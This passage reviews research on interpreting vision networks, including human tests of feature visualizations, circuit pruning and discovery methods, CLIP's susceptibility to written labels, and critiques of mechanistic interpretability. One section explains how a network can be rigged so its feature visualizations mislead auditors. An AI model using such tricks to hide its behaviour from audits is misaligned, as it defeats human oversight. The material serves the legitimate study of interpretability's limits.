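In the main part of that experiment, participants saw nine images that excite a neuron strongly and nine that excite it least. The images were either photographs or feature visualizations made with the method the Circuits team used. Participants answered correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with feature visualizations, where guessing would give 50%. They also answered almost four seconds faster with photographs. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and expected the feature visualizations to be more informative.

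A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 other neurons, found a wider gap of 91% to 72%. The Circuits team had described reading feature visualizations as something of a skill, but the ten participants with experience of such networks did no better than the thirteen without it.

The task was easy by design, because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the neuron's range, and the one that strongly activated the neuron was among the top 110 of 50,000. A neuron with a second, weaker function would look perfectly understandable in such a test. Oikarinen and Weng cite a later experiment by Zimmermann and others (2023), in which people quickly found neurons harder to understand once the test included more of the activation range.

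The Tübingen group then tested the main advantage claimed for feature visualization, that it separates causes from correlates. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, reasoned that someone who knows what makes a neuron fire should be able to predict how it responds when part of the image disappears. They again used InceptionV1, with 18 neurons from nine layers.

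Each trial used two copies of a photograph that strongly excited the neuron, each with a square of 90 × 90 pixels covered. One copy had the square where it reduced the activation most, and the other had it where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the neuron. The study recruited 323 people online, and its two first authors also took the test as experts.

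| Images shown as a guide | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Feature visualizations | 82% | 68% |
| Photographs | 92% | About 66% |

Feature visualizations helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Mixing the two, or blurring all but the most important patch of each photograph, gave similar scores. Participants would have scored 63% by choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible. The two experts beat the online participants by only 1 to 6 percentage points, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

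However, the covered square is often too coarse to separate related features. When a neuron fires for photographs of dogs' heads, it is useful to know whether it responds to the head, the snout or the fur, but one large square can hide all three. A visualization that correctly shows which one the neuron responds to might not help anyone in the test. The experiment also left out the 5×5 branches of the network, which contain the curve detectors. Its results are most relevant to neurons that researchers judged from pictures alone.

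### Neurons with misleading pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network's feature visualizations can be completely unrelated to what it does with photographs. They started with InceptionV1's last layer, where each neuron stands for one category. Let $F$ be the output of the neuron for feathers and $D$ the output of one for donuts. They added a small classifier whose output $E$ is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image, and built a new neuron $A$ that in effect computes

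$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big)$$

where $k$ is a very large number. For a photograph, the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$, so the neuron responds to feathers. During feature visualization the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$, so the synthesised image shows a donut. With such a circuit on every neuron in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The team could even make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa.

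A second trick needs no classifier. Feature visualizations usually excite a neuron far more than any photograph does, so one can add a unit that stays inactive until the activation exceeds anything a photograph produces. The team used this in another network, ResNet-50, to give all 512 neurons of one layer nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

The tricks matter mainly for audits, where a company could use them to hide what its model does. Nobody suspects InceptionV1's developers of tampering with it, but the second trick exploits a difference between the activations from synthesised images and those from photographs, which also exists in ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unmodified InceptionV1.

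They fed the visualization for a category, such as cats, back into the network and compared the resulting activations in each layer with those for photographs of cats. A score of 1 means the visualization is as similar to cat photographs as those are to one another, and 0 means it is no more similar to them than photographs of something else are. The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

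They conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". Their test is good evidence that, for the last layer, synthesised images reach the same answer as natural images by a different path through the network. It doesn't cover visualizations of neurons in the middle of the network, which have no correct label to compare them with. A curve detector in mixed3b is also much closer to the pixels, so there are fewer layers in which the two paths could differ.

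The paper also proves that the problem can't be fixed by making better images of the same kind. Feature visualization at best finds the inputs that give the highest and lowest activations, and these say little about the inputs in between. Consider two functions of a single number $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = x^4, \qquad g(x) = 1-(1-x)^4$$

Both $f$ and $g$ rise steadily from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, so their extremes are identical, but at $x=0.5$, $f$ is 0.06 and $g$ is 0.94. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, knowing the extremes can't guarantee even a correct judgment of whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is a worst-case result, so a particular neuron may still behave just as its visualization suggests.

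### How much of this applies to curve detectors?

The Circuits team had anticipated the problem with relying on extreme examples. It sampled photographs from across the whole range of 3b:379's activations, which provides the information that a feature visualization lacks. For the other nine detectors, rotated photographs and drawn curves provide some of the same information.

Examining the weights also protects against the kind of manipulation that Geirhos and colleagues devised. Anyone who traced the inputs of their deceptive neuron would find a donut detector, a feather detector and a classifier that switches between them. The team traced the curve detectors' inputs back to simple edges and found no such switch. The drawn curves are further evidence because they didn't come from optimisation.

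The seven methods overlap, however, so they amount to fewer than seven independent checks. The team checked Cammarata's labels using attribution pictures, which were themselves feature visualizations. The claim that the neuron detected curves that a person had missed therefore depends on feature visualization, the method being criticized, although the basic claim that it responds to curves does not.

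The criticism of relying on strongly exciting images has a good answer for curve detectors, apart from the weak responses that the team couldn't explain, but not for most of the roughly 3,000 neurons that Olah considered well understood. For many of these, the evidence was a quick look at a feature visualization and a set of photographs. Olah and colleagues considered this combination "already quite a strong argument", because the visualization shows what causes the neuron to fire and the photographs show how it behaves in practice. But if the photographs are the ones that excite the neuron most, both kinds of evidence cover only its strongest responses, so they can agree and still miss most of what it does.

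Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore hypotheses, but not to confirm them. The Circuits team studied curve detectors this way, forming ideas from the pictures and testing them with other experiments. It often did no such tests on the neurons it examined only briefly.

### Could the explanations have failed?

Leavitt and Morcos illustrate falsifiability with a series of increasingly strong hypotheses. Their example of a very weak one is "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (DNN means deep neural network). Nobody can refute this, because "foundation" has no clear meaning. The thread's first claim, about the "fundamental unit" of networks, has the same weakness.

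Predicting that such neurons exist is a little better, but finding them doesn't show that the network needs them. A stronger hypothesis is that removing them lowers accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos happened to choose curves for their strongest hypothesis. If single neurons matter, removing a curve-selective neuron should reduce accuracy on images that contain round objects, and the reduction should be larger for more selective neurons. If the network instead relies on combinations of neurons, removing a curve direction that mixes several neurons should reduce accuracy more than removing any single one.

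The Circuits team measured how much accuracy the network loses without its ten curve detectors, but only as an average over all images. The stronger test needs separate figures for objects with prominent curves, such as clocks and wheels, and for objects without them. It also needs the comparison with directions, which is more interesting now that Gorton has found curve detectors spread over several neurons.

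The damage from removing neurons doesn't show whether a network had to learn them, because a trained network has come to rely on all its neurons being present. In another 2020 study, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one category. These networks performed about as well as networks trained without the penalty, and sometimes better. Nobody in the Circuits thread tried an equivalent experiment for neurons that detect curves.

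Olah and colleagues called circuits "very much falsifiable" because researchers can test them by editing the weights. They added that statements about the behaviour of a small enough circuit become a matter of mathematical reasoning. Several of the curve experiments could have produced evidence against the claims they tested. The ten tuning curves might not have lined up in order, rounding off the corner of a drawn angle might not have changed the response, and the hand-written network might not have detected curves.

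The team did not set a rule in advance for what would count as failure, so it could attribute unexpected responses to labelling errors or, as with combing, add them to the description. Both decisions were reasonable, but having both options made the explanation harder to refute. It would have been better to specify beforehand, for example, what share of the neuron's output had to come from curves.

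The third charge mostly holds for neurons that were examined only briefly. A label such as "dog head" implies many testable predictions, and nobody tested them for most labels.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) revisits Leavitt and Morcos's complaint and finds some progress, in that researchers studying causes and mechanisms now more often state hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. The paper says that an explanation used for debugging needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of an intervention, and clear criteria for success. Whether curve detectors meet the first condition is still disputed, because researchers disagree on whether InceptionV1 has ten curve features, many, or one. The detectors partly meet the second condition and barely meet the third.

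### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Since 2020, researchers have developed programs that describe neurons automatically, as well as better ways to score the descriptions. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, explain why images that strongly excite a neuron are not enough to judge a description of it. Suppose a neuron responds to pets, and the test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

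| Description | Exciting images that fit it | Fitting images that excite the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% |

Someone who looks only at images that activate the neuron sees the middle column, where "animal" scores as well as "pet". Noticing that "animal" is too broad requires looking at images that fit the description but don't activate the neuron. The paper tested 18 scoring methods on descriptions that were deliberately too broad or too narrow, and only five reliably gave those descriptions lower scores. One of the five is the correlation between a description and the neuron's activations over all images.

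Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of neuron 3b:379's output, a figure that belongs in the middle column. "Any line or edge" would probably score higher, because it covers curves and much else, so the 55% can't show that "curve" is the right description. The better evidence comes from images that a broader description would include, such as drawn angles, straight lines and curves facing the wrong way, which excite the neuron less or inhibit it.

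### How well do descriptions predict neurons now?

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured this correlation using human raters. They had five programs describe 100 random neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. Online workers then marked which photographs fitted each description, without needing to know anything about the neuron. The best program reached an average correlation of 0.19, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. The other four were between 0.12 and 0.16.

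Labelling errors lower these figures. The workers were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 10 of 1,000 photographs show a lizard, a worker with that error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. The researchers used statistical corrections to reduce the effect of these errors. Cammarata's labels for rare curves had the same problem.

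In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) present a newer program that does very well on one measure and poorly on another. A language model suggests what a neuron detects, and an image generator draws five pictures of it. The program measures how strongly the pictures excite the neuron, and the language model uses the result to improve its suggestion. After ten rounds on a late layer of ResNet-50, pictures of the chosen concept excited the neuron more than a control image about 97% of the time. But the correlation between the description and the neuron's response to images was only 0.08.

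Both numbers can be right. Suppose a concept appears in a fraction $p$ of photographs and raises the activation by $d$ standard deviations. If everything else about the neuron's behaviour is unrelated to the concept, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{d\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{1+d^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

With $d = 2.7$ and bell-shaped variation, a photograph with the concept excites the neuron more than one without it about 97% of the time. But if only one photograph in a thousand contains the concept, $r$ is 0.085. The description correctly names something that excites the neuron, but gives almost no information about how the neuron responds to the other 999 photographs.

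The exact values also depend on how researchers measure the match between a description and a photograph. Both studies tested an older program, CLIP-Dissect, on the last stage of ResNet-50. Zaigrajew and colleagues used a model to judge the match and measured a correlation of 0.03, while the human raters' judgements gave 0.15 to 0.18. *LINE* also used a small language model from 2024, so better descriptions are probably already possible.

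Longer descriptions help too. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. For the neuron that responds to snow and skiing, the sum begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. In an automatic test by Oikarinen and colleagues, using about four concepts per neuron instead of one raised the average correlation in ResNet-50 from 0.18 to 0.29, which still leaves over 90% of the variation unexplained. Some neurons are simpler, such as one that responds to birds at every level of activation, though the kind of bird varies with the level.

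These figures come mostly from late layers, and a curve detector may well be easier to describe than a neuron that helps separate a thousand categories. Researchers could test the short descriptions in the thread's catalogue by asking people who have never seen the neurons to use them to predict the neurons' responses to random patches of photographs. A few hundred neurons from the first five layers would be enough to compare the carefully studied families with those the team labelled at a glance.

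## Does circuit analysis scale, and has it been of practical use?

The Circuits team spent months on ten curve detectors instead of the week it had planned, and said that a complete investigation would fill a book. If every group of ten neurons took three months, one team would need 250 years to study the 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1, which is tiny by today's standards.

The team replied that people can usually see the basics of a family at a glance. This is a fair answer for someone who wants a rough map of a network, but it helps less with an audit, where the aim is to find out whether a neuron also does something that nobody noticed at first.

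In the June 2020 talk, Olah suggested two ways circuit analysis might scale to very large models. The first was to understand circuits hierarchically, as small modules inside larger ones. The second was to study the differences between networks, or "diffs" in programmers' terms, so that researchers who had explained one network would not have to start from scratch with the next. Goh had unpublished work on diffs. This approach would save effort only if the networks were similar, and Li and colleagues had found that even retrained copies of one network differ a lot in their middle layers.

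Most later work on vision models had the narrower aim of writing programs that pick out the part of a network responsible for a single feature or category.

### Pruning a network down to one feature

The thread's diagram of the car detector shows inputs for windows, wheels and car bodies and leaves out all the others. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, asked what justifies that choice, and how much of the detector's behaviour the simplified circuit preserves. Their program scores every grid of weights in the network by its importance to one chosen neuron:

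$$S_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\Big|\,a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}\Big|$$

Here $a_{h,w}$ is what grid $k$ contributes at one of the $H \times W$ positions, and the derivative is how much the chosen neuron's response $f$ would change if that contribution changed slightly. A grid with large weights still gets a low score if its input is rarely active, or if later layers don't pass its signal on to the chosen neuron. The program adds the scores over 2,000 photographs, keeps the highest-scoring grids and sets the others to zero, without retraining.

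Hamblin and colleagues tried this on 60 random neurons in each of several networks, including InceptionV1. Pruning by scores of this kind preserved the neurons' responses better than keeping the largest weights. This matters for the thread, whose analyses mostly focused on the largest weights. Some neurons could be pruned much further than others. In AlexNet, 12,864 grids lead to the neuron conv3:56, and 13 of them were enough to reproduce its responses closely. The resulting diagram suggests that the neuron responds mainly to a magenta dot right of centre, which is much simpler than its feature visualization had implied. Other neurons lost their usual behaviour long before their circuits were simple enough to draw.

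Hamblin and colleagues also used the method to test a polysemantic neuron, which responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They pruned once with the terrier pictures and once with the cylinder pictures, and each resulting circuit, once small enough, stopped responding to the other kind of picture. When they split the pictures at random instead, the two circuits were almost the same. This supports the Circuits team's view that such neurons combine separate features, rather than detecting something subtle that terriers and cylinders share. However, the network was trained with a penalty that encourages sparse connections, which may have made its circuits easier to separate.

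Deleting weights can mislead in another way. In his 2023 series of posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper pointed out that pruning can itself be a form of training. In 2020, researchers had got networks to perform tasks just by removing the weights that didn't help. So a small circuit that reproduces a neuron's responses may not be the one the full network relies on. Testing this requires removing the circuit from the full network and seeing what stops working.

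### Removing a circuit to see what breaks

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, ran tests of this kind. Their program starts with some pictures of a concept and scores each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers:

$$A_{m,n} = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; |a_m(x)|\;\frac{\partial \lVert a_n(x)\rVert}{\partial a_m}$$

The score is high if the earlier neuron $m$ is active on these pictures and the later neuron $n$ is sensitive to $m$. The program picks a fixed number of neurons per layer. It then goes back and forth through the layers, each time choosing the neurons most strongly connected to those already selected in adjacent layers, until the selection stops changing.

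Given 100 photographs of cars, it found all four neurons in the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had drawn by hand. It also found other car neurons that the drawing had left out.

For the removal test, Rajaram and colleagues retrained InceptionV1 on composite pictures, each showing a pair of objects from different categories, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, so they knew which concepts the network needed. Cutting the circuit for one concept mostly damaged the network's recognition of pairs that include it. For example, after they cut the sports car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it spread its guesses about evenly over all the pairs with a loafer. Removing the most active neurons instead did less damage, and removing neurons with the largest weights did almost none.

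That last result counts against ranking weights by size alone. It counts less against the Circuits team, who started from a neuron they had already studied and then judged whether its largest inputs made sense. The program is also crude in that it must use a fixed number of neurons in each layer, whether or not the concept needs them.

### Maps of concepts

Both of these programs select neurons or connections between them, so they can miss a feature that many neurons share. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, built their map from directions in each layer instead. For one category, such as tow trucks, their method takes 50 photographs and proceeds in three steps:

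1. It divides each photograph into regions that the network represents similarly, starting from the last layer and splitting the regions further in earlier ones.
2. In each layer, it groups similar regions from all the photographs. Each group counts as a concept, such as "wheel" or "asphalt".
3. It connects concepts in different layers. The strength of a connection is the share of the later concept's regions for which a small push towards the earlier concept also moves the network towards the later one.

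In a map of VGG16, the concepts of wheels and asphalt combine into the concept of a wheel on the road. In the three networks that Kowal and colleagues mapped in full, the number of concepts per category peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through the network. It fell to about two in the last layer, typically one for the object and one for its background.

A map of four layers takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and a map of every layer takes about 36 hours. Mapping all 1,000 ImageNet categories would take 10 days for the small maps and four years for the full ones, or much less with many processors. This is fast compared with months for ten neurons, but the maps contain less information. A connection shows that wheels contribute to "wheel on the road", but not how the weights arrange the two, so such a map isn't enough to rewrite part of a network, as the Circuits team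 did for curves.

### Circuits in vision transformers

Many newer vision models are transformers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between parts of the image, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each part separately. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, treated every head and MLP as a node and searched for the connections that matter for one category. They adapted the method from language models, where *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* had reduced GPT-2 Small to 68 of its 32,000 connections for choosing a greater number.

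The method needs two versions of each photograph, the original $x$ and a copy $\tilde{x}$ in which an image generator has painted over the object. If $r_u$ is the output of node $u$ and $C$ is the set of connections in the circuit, node $v$ receives

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u \to v\, \in\, C} r_u(x) \;+\; \sum_{u \to v\, \notin\, C} r_u(\tilde{x})$$

The program switches the connections to the painted-over version one at a time. If the score for the correct category barely changes, the program leaves that connection out of the circuit.

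In a standard vision transformer, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections recognised the chosen category with near-perfect accuracy. They were about ten times smaller than equally accurate circuits from the best rival method. The test is fairly easy to pass, because a circuit for one category, such as corgis, only has to keep recognising that category.

Repeating the search for the same category with other photographs gave different circuits. Their overlap, the number of shared connections divided by the total number of distinct connections in the two circuits, was between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits of 100 connections each with an overlap of 0.6 have 75 in common. Żukowska and colleagues think that the network contains several partly overlapping routes to the same answer, and they suggest looking for a distribution of plausible circuits instead of a single true one. The differences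 could also arise because the program chooses more or less arbitrarily between connections of similar importance. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a partial remedy by guaranteeing that the choice of neurons stays the same under limited changes to the set of example images, although a stable choice can still be wrong.

A whole attention head or MLP is also a coarse unit, since it can handle many features at once. Other researchers have traced circuits between finer units. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traces how CLIP recognizes a tennis ball, from the edges on its two sides to a round object and then to a ball, much as the Circuits thread might have. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) trains an imitation of each MLP with 49,152 learned features and uses it to trace how pictures lead CLIP to abstract concepts.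 Removing the most important paths made CLIP less confident in its answers. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, 2025) extracts a separate circuit for each concept relevant to a single photograph.

### Are larger models easier to interpret?

Olah had hoped that stronger models would have clearer concepts, which would partly make up for their size. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They compared nine models, ranging from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. The training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million. They reused the two-photograph test from the earlier Tübingen experiments and collected over 130,000 answers about 767 neurons from more than 1,900 people.

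People guided by photographs were right about 80% of the time for every model. No model scored higher than InceptionV1, and the newest designs scored slightly lower. With feature visualizations, more accurate models tended to have lower scores. Researchers had developed feature visualization mainly on InceptionV1, which may have given it an advantage in that test, but this can't explain the results with photographs.

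The 80% score also depended on an easy task, which was to choose between the most extreme photographs. For two of the models, the researchers made the task harder by using photographs from around the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations instead of the very top. Scores fell sharply when the guides were photographs, and almost to chance when they were feature visualizations.

Larger models did not have clearer neurons, at least in this range of sizes. They may still have clearer features if these are combinations of neurons, and Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that their test assumes one feature per neuron. They also estimated that testing by hand all of the roughly 7,000 neurons they counted in InceptionV1 would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. That is affordable for one small network, but it would only measure how well people can match pictures and would not explain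 any of the network's weights.

### What the thread itself offered

The Circuits team's main practical demonstration was a prototype for tracing curves. It used the curve detectors to find the lines in a photograph and then fitted smooth mathematical curves to them. In one version, the team looked for neurons that respond to butterflies in general and combined them with the curve-fitting step. This single procedure could find a butterfly and return equations for its outline, without anyone having to program what a butterfly looks like.

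The team did not compare the prototype closely with existing software, and thought classical curve-tracing algorithms would probably do better. It presented the prototype as an exploration of what people could build from a network's internal parts. The idea is attractive, but the prototype is weak evidence of usefulness, because an engineer who needs to trace curves would still choose a classical algorithm.

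### Correcting a model that reads labels

The best practical results so far concern CLIP's tendency to follow written labels, as with the apple labelled "iPod". Rajaram and colleagues added the words for the wrong colour to pictures of red and green traffic lights, and CLIP then named the right colour only 3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so CLIP was following the text almost every time. The team's program used 50 example images to find a circuit that detects text, and removing that circuit raised the accuracy to 87%.

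Żukowska and colleagues tried a larger version with ImageNet photographs. They estimated the direction in which added text pushes each part of the circuit and subtracted that direction, rather than deleting the circuit.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with large text that succeed | 39.1% | 2.8% |
| Accuracy on photographs with the text | 34.7% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 57.0% | 55.8% |

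Changing random circuits of the same size did not have this effect, so the choice of connections mattered. When the text ran around the edge of the picture, the fix reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs more, from 57.1% to 49.9%. The circuits were built from 13 particular attack words, and an attacker can choose others. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) looks for the text-reading parts more generally. The neurons it finds respond to very different images that share only writing, and they seem to react to the shapes of text rather than its meaning.

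These are real improvements to a widely used model, and they came from searching its internals. But the work doesn't compare them with a much simpler fix, such as software that finds and blurs writing in a photograph before CLIP processes it. An earlier defence removed every neuron that seemed to recognise text. Rajaram and colleagues call their method more efficient than that one, but they don't report how the two perform on the same pictures.

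As an example of debugging, Kowal and colleagues describe a tricycle that ResNet50 classified as a rickshaw. The network matched the wheel and handlebars to tricycle concepts, but from an early layer onwards it matched the collapsible hood to rickshaw concepts. They say only that this may have caused the mistake, which they could easily have checked by digitally removing the hood. A person looking at the photograph might also have guessed that the hood was the cause without any map.

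### The critics' case

Two years before most of these applications, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works on the insides of neural networks in *Toward Transparent AI*. They wanted tools that help people identify problems and fix bugs, and they found that researchers often cherry-picked their results. Casper, a co-author, developed this criticism in *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence* and applied it explicitly to the Circuits thread.

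Casper started from the premise that AI safety needs interpretability mainly to find faults in systems where mistakes are dangerous. He therefore wanted methods to be tested on tasks that engineers care about, such as predicting how a system will respond to unusual inputs, changing its behaviour through edits, or replacing it with a simpler program. He also wanted them compared with simple baselines. He thought the work on circuits had achieved little by this standard. He accepted that the curve studies left little room for doubt about how curve-detecting neurons work, but he considered detecting curves a very simple task.

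He also argued that success on such tasks can't be extrapolated. People use neural networks for problems whose solutions they can't write down themselves, so if a researcher can easily guess how a circuit works, the problem probably didn't need a neural network. The dangerous faults of an advanced system are unlikely to be so simple. The hard part with such faults is coming up with the right hypothesis, and the field had relied on human experts for that. Casper concluded that automating this step was the only work on mechanisms the AI safety community should prioritise.

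The premise about curves is too strong, since programmers had tried for decades to detect them reliably in photographs. The team wrote its circuit by hand only after studying the network's solution. Casper's point about the reliance on experts is stronger.

One commenter on the posts defended basic research, arguing that a deep understanding of small mechanisms can be useful in ways that are hard to predict, as toy problems often have been in science. Casper found this plausible but vague, and doubted that the benefits would favour safety in particular. Another commenter thought full automation was too strict a requirement, because people can keep supplying ideas as long as the human labour grows much more slowly than the network, for example with the logarithm of its size.

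Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Their argument has four main steps:

1. Systems with countless weak interactions are best studied from the top down. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing molecules.
2. Large neural networks are such systems, and their complexity is what makes them powerful.
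3. An explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp, but a modern model's weights take up terabytes. Shortening them that much discards rare cases, which are often where the risks lie.
4. After more than a decade of investment, the practical returns are "roughly nonexistent". Feature visualization, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders all raised hopes that later tests disappointed.

They recommend putting fewer resources into studying mechanisms and more into "representation engineering", which finds and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons without explaining how the network produces them.

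The third step is the most serious problem for the automated methods. Żukowska and colleagues set their program to find circuits that keep more than 80% of the model's performance, which is reasonable for describing how the model usually recognises a corgi. But the photographs on which the circuit fails may be the unusual ones that a safety engineer needs to understand. The third step is weaker as an argument against all detailed explanation, because people can use a long explanation one part at a time.

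The CLIP results suggest that the fourth step is too harsh, but they also support part of the alternative. Żukowska and colleagues used a circuit to decide *where* to intervene, then subtracted a direction of activity, which is close to representation engineering. They didn't need to know how CLIP reads letters. It would be useful to know how much worse the defence works if one subtracts such directions everywhere, without finding a circuit first.

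### Full reverse engineering or one tool among many

Hendrycks and Hiscott were partly answering Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had argued in April 2025 for much more work on interpretability and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. They replied that an MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron, so the comparison suits their own approach better. Amodei also mentioned uses outside safety, such as explaining decisions when the law requires it, and gaining biological insight from models that currently predict DNA and protein sequences well without providing any.

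Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had announced a month earlier that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In one of their tests, the autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in what users write. In July 2025 Nanda, who leads the company's mechanistic interpretability team, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he no longer hoped to reverse engineer models fully. He now saw interpretability as one useful tool among many, with a "high chance" of being a "medium big deal".

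This is a large retreat from the challenge Olah set in 2020, to understand one network completely. The challenge may still be possible for InceptionV1, which has far fewer parameters than the language models Nanda's team studies. But few people now have a reason to meet it, since InceptionV1 is obsolete and partial methods already produce useful edits to newer networks.

### How much of the work machines now do

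Programs now do much of the searching that the Circuits team did by hand, selecting the neurons or connections that matter for a feature. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) extends Hamblin's pruning method from single neurons to whole categories. Language models can propose names for neurons, though the names often predict the neurons' responses poorly. *CoE* (2025) aims to describe whole circuits automatically.

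In these studies, people still do most of the work of turning a circuit into an algorithm. None of the programs takes a set of weights, generates the hypothesis that it rotates one pattern through ten orientations, draws stimuli to test this, and then writes a replacement. Casper compared that step to writing a program from examples of what it should do. AI systems have become much better at such programming since 2023. The curve detectors would make a good test because their algorithm is known in unusual detail. One could give an AI system the weights of a retrained copy of InceptionV1, with its neurons in a different order, and measure how long the system takes to produce a working curve circuit and how much of the network's accuracy that circuit preserves.
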